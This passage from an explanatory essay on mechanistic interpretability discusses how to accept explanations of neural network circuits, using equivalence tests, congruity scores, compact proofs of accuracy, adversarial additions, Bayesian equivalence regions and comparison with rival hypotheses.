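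The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on the indirect object task, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly initialised models of every size with 100 percent accuracy. These scores came from held-out inputs, so testing on new data would not have revealed the problem. With linear maps, the largest model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

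Researchers therefore have to specify in the registered plan what kind of map they may use, and they can check whether that kind is too flexible by running the same search on a random network. Linear maps did well on this check, but they assume that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a dispute in neuroscience over whether arbitrary linear maps are too permissive or unnecessarily restrictive. It mentions small recurrent networks that clearly store sequences non-linearly, but no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable that way.

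### When two explanations are the same

Many of the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network may differ only trivially. Counting the ones that differ meaningfully requires a definition of when two explanations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

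They define approximate equivalence using the distance between the two interpretations' sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest member of the other set. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a tolerance ε, which resembles a margin but applies to explanations instead of outputs. The result depends on the level of detail. If "sorts the list" is a single step, quicksort and mergesort have the same implementations, but more detailed versions of them don't.

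Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate whether two models share an interpretation without identifying it. They create variants of each model by altering components not involved in the task. Then they check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or the other model. Their congruity score is 1 if both outcomes are equally common and 0 if the variant is always closer.

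Sun and Toneva made 100 network variants of each of six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. All the variants were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, but it averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. An equivalence test on the networks' answers would have had little chance of distinguishing these programs.

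Congruity on the indirect object task averaged 0.73 within one of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva's null hypothesis is that two models do not share an interpretation, so, as in an equivalence test, the evidence has to show that they do. Anyone who used congruity as an acceptance rule would still have to decide how high it must be, including whether 0.43 between two sorting programs is high enough to count as the same explanation.

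### Other acceptance rules

Several other rules could replace an equivalence test or supplement it.

| Rule | What a pass shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence test | The difference on the tested kinds of input and intervention is probably below the margin | Someone has to justify the margin |
| Proof of performance | The network is at least as accurate as the proof states | So far it works only for very small networks |
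| Adversarial additions | No detail that an adversary added changed the result | It depends on the adversary's skill |
| Bayesian region of equivalence | The difference is probably below the margin, given the prior | Someone has to justify the prior as well |
| Comparison with a named rival | The explanation is better than that rival | Both explanations could be poor |

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that the model's one attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. They turned it into programs that compute a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy. These programs assume that the unexplained parts of the model reduce accuracy as much as they possibly could, instead of ablating them.

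Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs also proves how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. Accuracy measured this way averaged 99.92 percent. A program that used part of the explanation guaranteed 95.3 percent with about a four-millionth of the computation. Another used more of the explanation and needed a sixteenth of that computation, but guaranteed only 70.2 percent. An acceptance rule based on proofs would therefore have to limit computation as well as set a minimum accuracy, or every explanation would pass by brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours the method partly because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together.

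Proofs can also distinguish between competing explanations. Researchers had published two accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) couldn't derive a useful accuracy bound from either. They found structure that neither account described, and used it to guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as brute force. The earlier accounts may still be partly right, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

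The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the guaranteed bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically with crosscoders, tools that describe the activations of many layers with one set of features. Its bounds for individual MLP layers are informative, but the errors are still too large for a useful bound on a whole model.

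**Adversarial additions.** Redwood Research proposed an adversary that adds detail to a hypothesis. The combined version permits a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the addition permit it. Requiring a pass on the equivalence test after every addition would expose many errors that cancel out on average, but it would also reject some correct hypotheses by chance. If each of 20 independent tests has 95 percent power, a correct hypothesis passes all of them only 36 percent of the time. It would be fairer to repeat the adversary's most damaging test on new inputs.

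Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. It treats acceptance as provisional because a later argument may overturn an accepted explanation. Equivalence testing is compatible with that view, since anyone can still propose a harder test after a hypothesis passes.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true difference, and updates it with the data. The region of practical equivalence is the range from −m to m, where m is the margin. A common rule accepts equivalence if the central 95 percent of the updated distribution lies inside this region. In the loss example with 400 inputs, an observed difference of 0.02 and a margin of 0.05, a flat prior gives a 98 percent probability that the true difference is within the margin. With 100 inputs and the same observed difference, the probability is 83 percent.

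That probability is easier to use in a decision than a p-value, but it depends on the prior. Suppose earlier circuits of the same kind had differed from their models by about 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Using those figures as the prior lowers the probability from 98 to 95 percent with 400 inputs, and from 83 to 63 percent with 100. Researchers who found a circuit by search are likely to be optimistic about it, so it would be better for someone else to choose the prior. The Bayesian rule uses the same endpoint and margin as TOST, so it can't tell apart explanations that TOST can't.

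**Named rivals.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test their findings against explicit and meaningful alternative hypotheses. Unlike the wrong hypotheses used as controls, which are already known to be false, a rival is an explanation that someone might believe. The researcher looks for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, such as swapping the sorted halves to distinguish mergesort from quicksort. This addresses non-uniqueness directly, but it eliminates only the rivals that somebody has thought of. Beating a rival also doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, so the comparison works best alongside an equivalence test that the better explanation passes and the rival fails.

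### A necessary condition

In the comments on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a Redwood researcher suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to compute a prediction from a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the average result unchanged. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so passing doesn't prove the hypothesis, but if the prediction is false, something in the hypothesis must be wrong. For the same reason, passing an equivalence test is a reasonable necessary condition for accepting a hypothesis, but not a sufficient one.

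Passing an equivalence test is necessary for accepting a hypothesis only if the test requires no more than the hypothesis implies. The claim that an attention head copies names doesn't imply that the rest of the network is irrelevant, so a researcher shouldn't reject the claim because performance collapses when everything else is ablated. A hypothesis can also fail the test because there is too little data, which leaves open whether the hypothesized mechanism and the model are equivalent.

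Passing may be enough for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a system may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Passing may also be enough for the engineer in the invoice example, provided that new invoices resemble those in the test.

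A claim about which algorithm the network runs needs more evidence than a passed equivalence test. The researcher should test the intermediate steps as well as the final output, limit in advance the kind of map allowed between the algorithm and the network, and show that at least one serious rival hypothesis fails. Without that evidence, a weaker claim is appropriate. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to interpreting such results, recommends writing "a circuit faithful to" a behaviour under a named procedure, instead of "the circuit for" it.
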